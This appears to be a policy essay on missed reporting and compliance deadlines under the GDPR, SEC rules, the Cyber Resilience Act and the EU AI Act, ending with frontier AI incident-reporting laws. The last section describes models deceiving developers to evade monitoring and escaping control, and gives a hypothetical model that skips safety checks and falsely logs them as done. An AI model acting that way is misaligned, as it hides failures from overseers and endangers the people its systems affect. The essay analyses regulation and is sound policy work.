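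The Irish data protection authority fined Twitter €450,000 in 2020 after a delay in internal reporting. By 3 January 2019, staff at the American parent company had judged that a software fault might be a reportable breach. They did not follow the internal procedure for passing it on, so the data protection officer of the Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible, did not learn of it until 7 January. The subsidiary notified the authority the next day. The authority held that the subsidiary should have known by 3 January, so the internal delay did not extend its deadline.

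Flagstar, an American bank, got its disclosure wrong even though the right people had the information. Hackers attacked it in January 2021, before Item 1.05 existed. On 25 January, it announced that it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information. According to the SEC, it had learned the day before that the attackers had taken names, Social Security numbers and account balances. It corrected the announcement on 9 February.

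The SEC found that the Flagstar executives in charge of disclosure had received regular updates. But the bank's procedures did not set out what to consider in judging materiality, who had to make the judgement, or how to record it. Flagstar paid $3.5 million in December 2024 without admitting or denying the findings.

### Breaches that nobody reported

European authorities received an average of 443 breach notices a day in 2025, or about 160,000 over the year, according to DLA Piper's *Personal data breaches in Europe reach 443 per day* (2026). The daily average was up 22% from 2024. The total does not measure how many notices arrived late, and it cannot measure how many firms failed to send a required notice.

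Comparing countries gives a rough idea of how much reporting habits matter. In the year to January 2025, Dutch organizations sent about 33,000 breach notices and German ones about 28,000, though Germany has nearly five times as many people. Dutch firms surely do not lose data more than five times as often per head. They had more practice at reporting, because the Netherlands has required breach notices since 2016, two years before the GDPR applied. Either many German firms don't report breaches they should, or many Dutch firms report trivial ones, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

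In 2018 the accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared cyberattacks that American companies had disclosed with attacks that companies had withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of discovery for the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% for the withheld ones. They concluded that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks, and estimated that managers disclosed an attack when investors already thought it about 40% likely that one had happened.

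The study could include a withheld attack only if somebody eventually exposed it. Outsiders are probably more likely to expose large attacks, which would make the withheld attacks look worse than they were on average. The study also predates Item 1.05. It is good evidence that companies hid some serious attacks, but not a reliable estimate of how many.

### Why firms report late or not at all

Some firms cannot report an incident because they have not noticed it. Among Debevoise's 26 companies, 65% disclosed that the incident had disrupted their operations, as did 68% in edgar.tools' larger set. An attack that stops order processing is obvious, while an attacker who quietly copies a database may go unnoticed for months. But disruptions also cost more and are harder to hide, so these figures are as consistent with firms deliberately staying silent about other incidents as with firms failing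 to detect them.

The evidence is clearer that firms are unsure what counts as material. Of the 26 companies, only nine identified a material impact, seven in their first filing and two later. The other 17 filed under Item 1.05, headed "Material Cybersecurity Incidents", without identifying one. AT&T did so in July 2024, after hackers stole phone and text message records covering nearly all of its customers. It said it had not yet determined whether the incident was reasonably likely to affect its finances materially. SEC staff questioned its use of Item 1.05 and rejected its argument that an incident could be material without any material impact to disclose.

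These companies were already telling the public about an attack, so they had little to hide. If AT&T's lawyers and the SEC's staff could not agree on what the word covered, a smaller company's security manager is unlikely to be sure during an incident.

Some companies asked the SEC for a numerical trigger, such as a set percentage of revenue, which could have reduced the doubt. The SEC refused because a breach can seriously harm a company's reputation without crossing a financial threshold. As a result, each company has to make its own judgement, which takes time, and the reporting period doesn't start until it has done so.

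Lawyers tend to attribute the plateau in GDPR breach notices to fear of the consequences. DLA Piper (2025) reported that daily notices had risen only slightly, from 335 to 363, and thought organizations were growing wary of the investigations, fines and compensation claims that might follow. This doesn't fit well with the increase to 443 a year later, because firms had no obvious reason to be less afraid. Regulators issued about €1.2 billion in fines in 2025, about the same as in 2024, bringing the total since 2018 to €7.1 billion (DLA Piper, 2026). Either fear was never the main reason for the plateau, or something stronger outweighed it in 2025.

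Firms can also gain by keeping quiet. edgar.tools found that 41 of 61 companies' shares fell in the five trading days after an Item 1.05 filing, with a median change of −2.4%. Roughly half would have fallen by chance. For a company worth $2 billion, 2.4% is $48 million, more than 13 times what Flagstar paid. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) also measures price changes from the day before the filing to five trading days after it. A window like this leaves out any earlier fall, such as one that came when customers first noticed an outage.

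A cynical manager might use the figures from Amir and his colleagues to justify hiding an attack. If disclosing an attack lowers the share price by 0.7% and getting caught hiding it lowers the price by 3.6%, silence costs less on average whenever the chance of discovery is below about 19% (0.7 ÷ 3.6). But the hidden attacks were probably worse, so disclosing them promptly would have lowered the price by more than 0.7%, and silence would have been tempting even at higher chances of discovery. Fines and lawsuits for concealment make silence less attractive.

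Confusion about the reporting threshold and about who decides probably explains most of the delay among the large listed companies in these samples. Deliberate silence is harder to prove, but the evidence for it comes mainly from serious attacks, which are the most important ones to report.

### Reports that firms send to be safe

The same uncertainty leads other firms to report too much. The GDPR does not require firms to report breaches that are unlikely to put people at risk, such as the theft of a strongly encrypted laptop whose key is safe. Firms face no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

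Suppose a firm has sent a customer's invoice to the wrong address. Notifying the authority would cost €1,500 in staff time. The firm estimates a 10% chance that the mistake is reportable, a 5% chance that the authority would find out without a notice, and a likely fine of €500,000 if both are true. Its expected loss from not reporting is €2,500 (0.1 × 0.05 × €500,000), so it should send the notice even though the mistake is probably not reportable.

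But if the firm also thinks there is a 1% chance that the notice will prompt an investigation costing €200,000, reporting costs €3,500 on average and staying silent is cheaper. Investigations are much more likely after a serious theft than after a stray invoice, so a firm that reasons this way may report its small mistakes and hide its large ones. A country could then receive too many notices overall but too few about serious incidents.

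In the United States, over-reporting appears in companies' choice of filing item. On 21 May 2024 the director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance asked companies to stop using Item 1.05 for incidents they had not found to be material. He suggested Item 8.01, which covers other events that a company chooses to announce and has no deadline. Debevoise counted the filings before and after that date.

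| | 18 December 2023 to 21 May 2024 | 21 May to end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Item 8.01 | 6 | 28 |

Companies made about five disclosures a month in both periods, so the statement seems to have changed which item they filed under more than how often they disclosed. The Item 1.05 filings also became more informative, as five of the nine later filers identified a material impact straight away, compared with two of the 17 earlier ones. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counts from April 2024 and finds a similar pattern, with 26 companies using Item 8.01 and 15 using Item 1.05.

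The change also made it easier for companies to put off deciding whether an incident is material. Gerding (2024) pointed out in *SEC Corporation Finance Chief Addresses Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents* that a company that files under Item 8.01 must still make that decision without unreasonable delay. Three companies moved from Item 8.01 to Item 1.05 in 2024. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the other companies that filed under Item 8.01 decided that their incidents were immaterial or never finished deciding.

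The EU's Digital Omnibus proposal on data rules would instead extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and provide a common reporting form, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Firms would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to put people at high risk. They already apply that test when deciding whether to tell those people, so they would have to classify each breach once instead of twice.

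Today, a firm that is unsure of the risk should generally report a breach, because the exemption covers only breaches unlikely to cause any risk. The proposal would also reverse this default, because a firm unsure whether the risk was high could more easily justify not reporting. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* records that Europe's data protection authorities, which have to read the 443 notices a day, nonetheless supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline in February 2026. Parliament's committees had a draft report on the proposal in June.

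### Reporting in stages and in one place

Reporting in stages lets a firm disclose an incident before it understands what happened. The GDPR allows firms to send missing details later, and half of the 26 companies in Debevoise's sample amended their first SEC filing. The amendments were not always useful. Greenberg Traurig found that they often did not say clearly when the company had discovered the new information, and mostly confirmed that operations had resumed without material impact.

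The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report in stages. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available, so a manufacturer that needs six months to write the fix has more than six months to file the report. For severe incidents, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notice.

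A firm can send a 24-hour warning without knowing how much damage the attackers have done, so short first deadlines should reduce the delay caused by classifying incidents. Detection is harder here than under the GDPR because the attack happens on a customer's equipment. The duty covers only flaws for which there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has used them, and much of that evidence will come from customers or outside researchers. A manufacturer with no working address for security complaints may not learn of an exploited flaw for a long time.

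Misunderstandings about the duty could also make firms reluctant to report. Brombach (2026), in *CRA Reporting*, a guide on a security company's blog, told manufacturers that they must publish a "public report". ENISA instead describes a notice sent through a secure platform to national response teams and to ENISA itself. The response teams can delay passing it on in exceptional cases. A manufacturer that believed the blog would overestimate how much reporting would harm its reputation.

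The platform was not yet available when Brombach wrote on 3 September, eight days before the duty began. It was running by 14 September, when *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reported its launch. Manufacturers had little or no time to practise on it, whereas American brokers had nine months to test their systems before one-day settlement. The duty is less than three months old, so it is too early to judge whether manufacturers are complying.

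A single portal mainly saves work at the filing stage. A bank that loses customer data in the EU may have to notify its data protection authority, its financial supervisor and a national cybersecurity agency, each on a separate form. The Digital Omnibus would route reports under the GDPR, NIS2, the financial sector's DORA rules and several other laws through one entry point. Conventus Law says a severe-incident report under the Cyber Resilience Act could also satisfy NIS2 if it contained the required information.

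White & Case (2026) expects the effect to be limited because some duties would remain outside the entry point. Denmark told the other member states that it wanted more simplification, according to a Council of the EU document. In the German customer records example, the company took more than a day to confirm the theft and another week to judge its importance, while filling in a form takes hours. A portal that replaced three forms with one would not have changed either deadline.

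A single reporting portal might help smaller firms, which have no lawyer on call to work out where each report goes. After the Commerce Department introduced a dedicated portal for metal tariff requests, the number of rejected forms fell sharply. But a firm won't look for a portal unless it knows the rules cover it, and about three in five of the German companies thought to be covered by NIS2 had not registered by the March deadline.

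New laws may already have raised the number of GDPR notices. TechRadar's *EU issued over €1.2bn in GDPR fines in 2025* lists them among the causes of the 22% rise, along with geopolitical tensions and new technology. DORA began to apply in January 2025, and a bank that must classify every serious IT failure for its supervisor is more likely to notice that one of them exposed personal data. NIS2 explains less of the rise in Germany, where it took effect only in December 2025. Attacks may also have increased, and a count of notices can't show how much of the rise came from new laws and how much from more attacks.

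### Legal protection for firms that report

Under NIS2, notifying does not by itself increase a firm's liability, but regulators can still penalize the poor security that the report reveals. White & Case warns that a firm that notifies may face parallel proceedings over the same facts in several member states.

The SEC gave companies limited protection when it adopted Item 1.05. A company that files late does not lose the use of Form S-3, the short form that lets it sell new shares quickly, and it has some protection from securities fraud claims over the failure to file. The SEC refused to protect good-faith judgements about materiality that later prove wrong. The protections came with the rule, so there is no earlier period of reporting without them for comparison.

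Banks oppose the rule. In SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking*, filed in May 2025, trade groups argued that companies were still confused about whether to use Item 1.05, Item 8.01 or neither, despite repeated guidance. In April 2026, according to the legal blog freewritings.law, five associations asked the SEC to rescind the requirement, or at least to narrow it and add explicit protection for forward-looking statements.

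The banks also argue that their confidential reports to bank regulators already give the government what it needs, according to American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (2026). The government can indeed respond to an attack without a public announcement, but the SEC wrote Item 1.05 for investors, who do not see those reports. The agency argued that late disclosure leaves shares mispriced and lets insiders or the attackers themselves trade on what the public doesn't know.

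## What this predicts for staged AI rules

The EU's AI Act covers nearly every firm that sells or uses an AI system in the EU, and it contains most of the kinds of procedural windows that firms have missed under other laws. Some of its dates have moved, one exemption requires paperwork, and some products need a certificate from bodies that governments have been slow to set up. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its strictest duties have not begun, so earlier misses can be used to predict which firms will miss these duties and why, and the predictions can be checked later.

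### The timetable after July 2026

Short of a ban, the Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems. Stand-alone systems are those used for a purpose listed in Annex III, in fields such as hiring, education and access to essential services. Product-embedded systems are products, or safety components of products such as medical devices, that need an outside safety check under other EU laws. The Act calls the firm that develops a system the provider and the firm that uses it the deployer.

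The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws. Mondaq reports that negotiators expected a deal in late April but disagreed about which products to cover. Parliament approved the change on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared on 24 July, nine days before the main high-risk rules were due to apply.

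| Date | What starts to apply | Date before the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful uses, and a duty to train staff in AI | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes, and machine-readable marking of output by new generative systems | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None (new bans) |
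| 2 December 2026 | Marking by generative systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for product-embedded high-risk systems | 2 August 2027 |

The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start a set time after it confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready, and no later than fixed dates in 2027 and 2028. Parliament and the Council kept only the fixed dates. Firms now know their deadlines, but the standards may not be ready by then.

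### What older systems and smaller firms are spared

A high-risk system that is on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. The amendment extends this exemption to all units of the same type and model, provided at least one was lawfully sold before that date. If a software company sells its first licence for a CV-screening tool on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version to other customers without complying, while a rival that makes its first sale a day later has to comply before selling. Systems meant for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

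The firm therefore gains by launching before the date, and gains more the longer it leaves the product unchanged. Providers will probably hurry some launches into the autumn of 2027. Some may also put off a redesign that would make a system safer, because the redesign would bring it under the rules. But AI software changes often, so many systems will lose the protection within a year or two.

Smaller firms get two kinds of relief, one of which, a lower maximum fine, is automatic. For most firms, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small and medium-sized firms already faced the lower of the two, and the amendment extends this to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger. A small mid-cap with €120 million in turnover now faces a maximum fine of €3.6 million instead of €15 million.

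The other kind requires the firm to act. Both groups may use a shorter form for their technical documentation, and small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies may run a simpler quality management system. Neither option is much use until the Commission writes the form and the guidelines on quality management. All eligible firms will get the lower fines because they don't have to ask for them, but use of the short form will depend on whether firms hear of it before they finish the long one.

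Some firms may wrongly assume they count as small mid-caps under the AI Act. The Act still uses the Commission's original limits for that category, not the higher ones in the pending GDPR change. Unless the Commission raises the Act's limits, a firm with 900 staff could qualify for relief under the amended GDPR but not under the AI Act.

### An exemption that providers grant themselves

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked, shows that the exemption in Article 6 survived. A system that does one of the listed jobs is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. At least one of four conditions has to hold:

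- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human judgement unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares the ground for an assessment that someone else makes.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets a condition for the exemption. A tool that converts CVs into one format probably qualifies for the exemption, but one that predicts from a CV how well an applicant will perform does not.

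The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies. It must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to any authority that requests it. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration, but A&O Shearman, another law firm, reported during the negotiations that both Parliament and the Council had put it back. The final text keeps the registration but shortens the entry. A provider must still name the condition it relies on but no longer has to summarize its reasons.

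Suppose full compliance would cost a provider €100,000 and the exemption paperwork €5,000. If an authority rejects the claim, the provider must also pay for full compliance and a €50,000 fine. Claiming the exemption is cheaper on average whenever the chance of rejection is below about 63% ((100,000 − 5,000) ÷ 150,000), so a provider can save money on average even with a claim it thinks is probably wrong. Importers asked for more tariff relief than they needed because Commerce might refuse, and hedging is easier here because nobody reviews a claim in advance.

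A provider can also save the €5,000 by deciding that its system does not do a listed job. That decision needs no registration, so authorities have no record to look up. Some cautious providers will instead comply in full with rules they could avoid, as exporters did when they applied for licences they did not need.

The database will therefore probably miss many systems that qualify for the exemption and include some that don't. To test this, an authority could draw a random sample of systems that do listed jobs, whether registered or not. The prediction would be wrong if nearly all the eligible systems were registered and nearly all the registered ones were eligible. No such data can exist yet, because Article 6 does not apply to stand-alone systems until December 2027.

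### Preparation that bunches at the end

The postponement favoured providers that had waited. A provider that spent €100,000 to be ready for August 2026 spent it 16 months early, which costs about €8,600 at 7% interest, and it may have to redo some work when the standards appear. Waiting makes sense only when a firm is fairly sure a date will move, and firms now have more reason to think that AI dates do. Most providers of stand-alone systems will probably do most of their compliance work in the second half of 2027.

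Providers who worked steadily from August 2026 would do half of the work before April 2027. A survey that asked the same providers a factual question every few months, such as whether they had written their technical documentation, could refute the prediction if it found about half of the work done by then.

Bunching alone would not prove that the postponement caused it, because companies also switched to SEPA late in countries that had never had an extension. The Cyber Resilience Act allows a better comparison. Its main duties are due to apply on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's stand-alone rules, and some firms fall under both laws. If those firms prepare for both at the same pace, the history of postponement probably made little difference.

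The surveys so far cannot settle the question.

| Source | Who answered or was assessed | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Monitor on Deloitte | 500 managers working with AI in Germany, 2024 | Company had started preparing | 26% |
| Vienna.at on CRIF, EY and Business Circle | Companies, about a year before August 2026 | Had taken few or no steps | 64% |
| Poland Insight on EY | Medium and large Polish companies, published early 2026 | Were taking action | Over 70% |
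| Vision Compliance | The firm's own clients, April 2026 | Had taken no meaningful steps | 78% |
| Sprinkling Act | 50 European AI companies, April 2026 | Had no public position on the Act | 96% |

As with the GDPR, much of the spread in the results comes from differences in the questions. "Taking action" could mean one meeting with a lawyer, while Vision Compliance (2026), which sells help with compliance, looked for "meaningful steps". Sprinkling Act's *EU AI Act Readiness* (2026), by another advisory firm, relied on websites, filings and press releases. It found that 74% of the companies had a high-risk system, which is unsurprising because the sample was built around health, finance, hiring and education. Its 96% figure measures a lack of public disclosure, and few companies publish their legal analysis even when they have one.

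In the Deloitte survey reported by Tech Monitor, nearly 36% of managers felt well prepared, but only 26% said their companies had started preparing. Either some thought they had little to do, or "well prepared" meant confidence more than work. By contrast, 73% of companies in Vienna.at's survey saw a high or very high need to change their AI systems, but 64% had done little or nothing.

The Polish survey is the only one in the table that shows change over time. Poland Insight (2026) reports a rise of 13 percentage points in a year, so Polish firms were making progress while the August 2026 date still stood. Their answers after the postponement would be much more useful.

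Other governments have also delayed or eased the start of their AI laws. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024, and in August 2025 its legislature moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, but the government promised at least a year without fines. Because the largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, the promise gave firms little extra reason to wait.

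Korean firms were already behind before the rules took effect. About a month earlier, Startup Alliance, a support organization, surveyed 101 AI startups and found that only 2% had a proper plan for complying. If firms catch up gradually during 2026, the grace period did little harm. A jump in compliance just before the grace period ends would suggest that they treated its end as the real deadline.

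### Firms that misjudge whether the Act covers them

Small firms were unsure what the GDPR required of them, and they face harder questions under the AI Act. A firm has to know which of its tools count as AI, whether it is a provider or a deployer, and whether any of its uses are on the high-risk list.

Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, asked a representative sample of 604 companies in 2025 whether the Act affected them. Of these, 23% thought it affected them as users and 1% as providers, while 32% said it did not. Another 30% were still checking and 11% had not looked into it.

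Those answers separate firms that have missed the rule (11%) from firms that have decided it does not apply to them (32%). Most surveys do not make this distinction. Many of the 32% are probably right, because only 215 of the 604 companies used AI. Firms still checking could end up in either group, and some may never finish checking.

The Act's staff training duty has applied since February 2025 to any business that uses AI in its work, however small. Yet only 138 companies in the whole sample said that the Act affected them, so at least 77 of the 215 that use AI, or 36%, did not see themselves as covered by a duty that already bound them. The amendment has since weakened that duty, and firms must now support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

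Of the 138 companies, about 70% expected to have at least one high-risk system, 29% gave no number, and only 2% expected none. This is strange because most everyday uses of AI, such as drafting emails, fall well outside the high-risk list. Many companies seem to think the Act consists only of the high-risk rules, so a company with an ordinary chatbot says it is unaffected.

According to an IAPP contributor, small deployers of systems that really are high-risk often make a different mistake. They assume the vendor's paperwork covers them too. But deployers have duties of their own, and a vendor's certificate cannot show how a clinic or a recruitment agency used the system. The contributor is drawing on experience and gives no count, so it is hard to say how common this mistake is. Researchers could test this prediction by asking a sample of small firms to classify their own AI uses and having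 specialists classify the same uses. If the two classifications agreed nine times out of ten, the prediction would fail.

New York City has run something close to this experiment since July 2023, when it began enforcing a law on automated tools that help choose staff. Employers that use these tools must commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does.

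Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Under 5% of the employers had published an audit, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 391 used a covered tool. If a fifth did, about 23% of those 78 employers published an audit, and if only 18 did, all of them published one.

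An employer with no audit on its website may never have heard of the law, may have a tool the law doesn't cover, or may have interpreted "substantially" in a way that exempts its tool. An unfavorable audit could also help a rejected candidate sue, which gives employers another reason to choose that interpretation. The city learned little from its own checks. The state comptroller's auditors reported in December 2025 that the city department enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible problems among the same companies.

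A registration duty like the EU's would have helped in New York, because employers that decided the law did not apply to them would have left a record. But the EU duty falls only on providers. A deployer that wrongly decides it has no high-risk system files nothing, so European researchers may also end up counting missing documents.

### Duties that the postponement left in place

In July, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) described the EU as "delaying the AI Act". That is fair shorthand for a headline, but a small firm might read no further. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site about the Act, explains more accurately that the amendment delayed one part of the Act and expanded another. A firm that equates the Act with its high-risk rules, as many in Bitkom's survey seem to, could easily conclude that nothing is due until December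 2027.

Two sets of duties began on 2 December 2026, 131 days after the amendment appeared, whereas firms had 25 months to prepare for the GDPR. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fines as €35 million or 7% of turnover for breaking the new bans, and €15 million or 3% for failing to mark AI output.

Well-staffed companies easily learned of the marking duty. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text written by its Claude models. But the duty falls on providers of AI systems, including a four-person company that sells a logo generator built on someone else's image model. That company may assume that the model's developer has handled the marking.

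The bans cover more than their nickname, the ban on "nudifiers", suggests. A provider breaks them by selling a system made to produce the forbidden images. It also breaks them if its system lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatably get such images from it without significant technical changes. A photo-editing app not designed for this purpose could therefore be illegal. Its owner may know about the bans, wrongly assume they don't apply, and never test the app.

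The new duties are three days old, so nobody can yet say how many firms missed them. Researchers could sample a few hundred generative tools that were on sale before August 2026, check early next year whether their output is marked, and ask the firms that failed what they had believed about the deadline. The misunderstanding would be a poor explanation if most of those firms knew the December date, or if unmarked output were equally common among tools launched after August, which never had a later deadline.

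Official summaries should limit the confusion among firms that read them. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, for example, lists the bans and their December date before the postponement. Enforcement has not paused either. The European AI Board, where national authorities coordinate, had enforcement priorities and the transparency duties on its agenda in September, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026).

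### Help that arrives after the deadline

Some firms will be late however well they plan. A provider needs technical standards to know what to build. Some providers also need a certificate from a notified body, an organization that a national authority has approved to check products. If a country has no authority, it can't approve notified bodies, and its providers may have to look for a certificate abroad. The amendment cites delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities as the main reason for its new dates.

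The Commission was due to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk by 2 February 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) wrote in May that they were still a draft, open for comments until 23 June, so the final version would be at least 141 days late. The Commission must also publish a template for monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027, three months before the stand-alone rules apply. The same delay would push the template to 21 January 2028, seven weeks after the rules start.

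Member states were also late in naming their authorities, which they had to do by 2 August 2025. Germany's draft law dates from September 2025, according to MyBusinessFuture. Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) announced that the Bundestag was due to pass the law on 11 June 2026, ten months after the deadline. In a written statement to the Bundestag in March, Kilian (2026) reported considerable uncertainty, especially among European technology firms.

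Makers of AI-enabled products may face a queue in 2028. The amendment lets notified bodies that already check such products assess the AI inside them for now, but these bodies must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules start. If national authorities take longer than that to decide on the applications, manufacturers could be left waiting like exporters who have filed everything with BIS and received no answer.

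The rules that did start on time give mixed evidence. In *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts* (31 July 2026), Bitkom complained that firms had in effect been given no time to prepare for the August transparency duties, despite a two-year run-up, because key guidance had only just appeared. Bitkom represents the affected companies and wanted lenient enforcement, and firms did not need guidance to tell customers they were talking to a chatbot. It had a stronger case on machine-readable marking, where firms have to choose a technical method.

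Late guidance did not, however, stop a handful of large, well-advised companies from responding to the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission published its code of practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, on 10 July 2025, 23 days before those duties began. Several of the companies had taken part in drafting it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta knew about the code and refused to sign it.

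But a signature is evidence of intention more than of compliance. The Commission could not fine anyone under these duties until August 2026, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Uuk reports that in July 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, was still explaining to signatories how studying the way people use a model could count as monitoring it. The group is also small enough for the AI Office to meet everyone in one room. It has no such contact with the users of hiring software, so the good start on general-purpose models is weak evidence of how well those users will comply.

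The explanation based on late help would be wrong if standards, guidance and authorities were all in place by mid-2027 and just as many firms were late. If missing authorities cause firms to miss deadlines, providers in countries that named their authorities on time should be further along than similar firms in Germany, which did not.

### The case for postponing and the case against

The best argument for the postponement is that keeping the August 2026 date would have punished firms for delays they didn't cause. Providers would have had to guess at standards, pay to redo the work later, and compete for certificates from bodies that barely existed. Small firms would have suffered most, since they cannot afford lawyers to help them anticipate the standards. Differences between countries would also have grown, because only some had working authorities. According to the European Parliament's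 *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the new dates are meant to give time for the necessary standards and support.

One objection is that time alone changes little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because she thinks the EU has only given itself more time. If she is right, firms will have much the same complaints in late 2027. Stan found that industry groups called the EU's wider programme of cutting rules too slow, while digital rights groups said it went too far.

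A stronger objection concerns the people these systems judge. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects someone in 2027, that person will lack protections that were due to apply in August 2026. Grandfathering extends the loss beyond 16 months. A hiring tool first sold in October 2026 would have had to comply under the old timetable, but under the new one it can stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its design stays the same, unless a public authority uses it.

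Missing standards justified postponing the duties that depend on them, but the EU could have done it with less harm. It could have kept an early, simple duty, such as requiring firms to list their AI systems, which needs no technical standard and would have made many of them realize that the Act applied to them. It could also have ended grandfathering for systems launched after August 2026, since their providers knew what was coming. Finally, it could have decided sooner. The Commission proposed the delay more than eight months before the old date, but a careful provider could not rely on it until 24 July and had to keep paying for preparations until then.

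## What this predicts for AI safety reporting

The AI Act's high-risk rules cover thousands of firms, many of which may not realize it. Separate rules require the few companies that build the most powerful models to report serious incidents to a government. These companies track AI law closely, so if they report late or not at all, it is unlikely to be because they didn't know they had to. In 2026, models from several of them broke into outside organizations' computers, and apparently no company had to report any of these incidents to a US state.

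### Who must report what

California, New York and Illinois have passed reporting laws for "frontier" developers. In California and New York, these are companies that have trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The EU AI Act has two reporting duties, one for high-risk systems and one for the largest general-purpose models.

| Duty | Applies from | Who receives the report | First report due |
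|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours, on the same test |
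| AI Act, Article 73 (2024 text) | With the high-risk rules | Authority of the country where the incident happened | 15 days after awareness, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident" and lists four kinds:

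- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and only if the model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or evaded control.
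- The developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that all three states define the term identically. Only the last kind can apply before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied the weights of a leading model and sold them abroad, the developer would not have to tell any of the three states unless someone was hurt or a catastrophe followed. The EU's code of practice is broader because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

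The state laws also require some companies to report without setting a penalty for those that don't. Every frontier developer has to report in California, but the state can fine only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and no more than $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same gap, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

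### One accident under five rules

Suppose it is March 2028, when all five duties should apply. An American developer has sold a German city a tool that times the traffic lights and is built on the developer's own frontier model. The model has been skipping safety checks and falsely logging them as done.

On Monday 6 March a cyclist is badly hurt at a junction where two lights were green at once. The city complains to the developer on Wednesday. At 9 a.m. on Monday 13 March, an engineer finds the false entries and links them to the crash. A safety committee decides on 20 March that this was a critical safety incident.

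| Duty | What starts the clock | Date in the example | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovering the incident | 13 March, or 20 March if discovery means the committee's decision | 28 March or 4 April |
| New York and Illinois | Learning enough for a reasonable belief | 13 March, 9 a.m. | 16 March, 9 a.m. |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Becoming aware of the serious incident | 8 March | 23 March at the latest |
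| AI Act, Article 55, under the code | Becoming aware that the model was involved | 13 March | 28 March |

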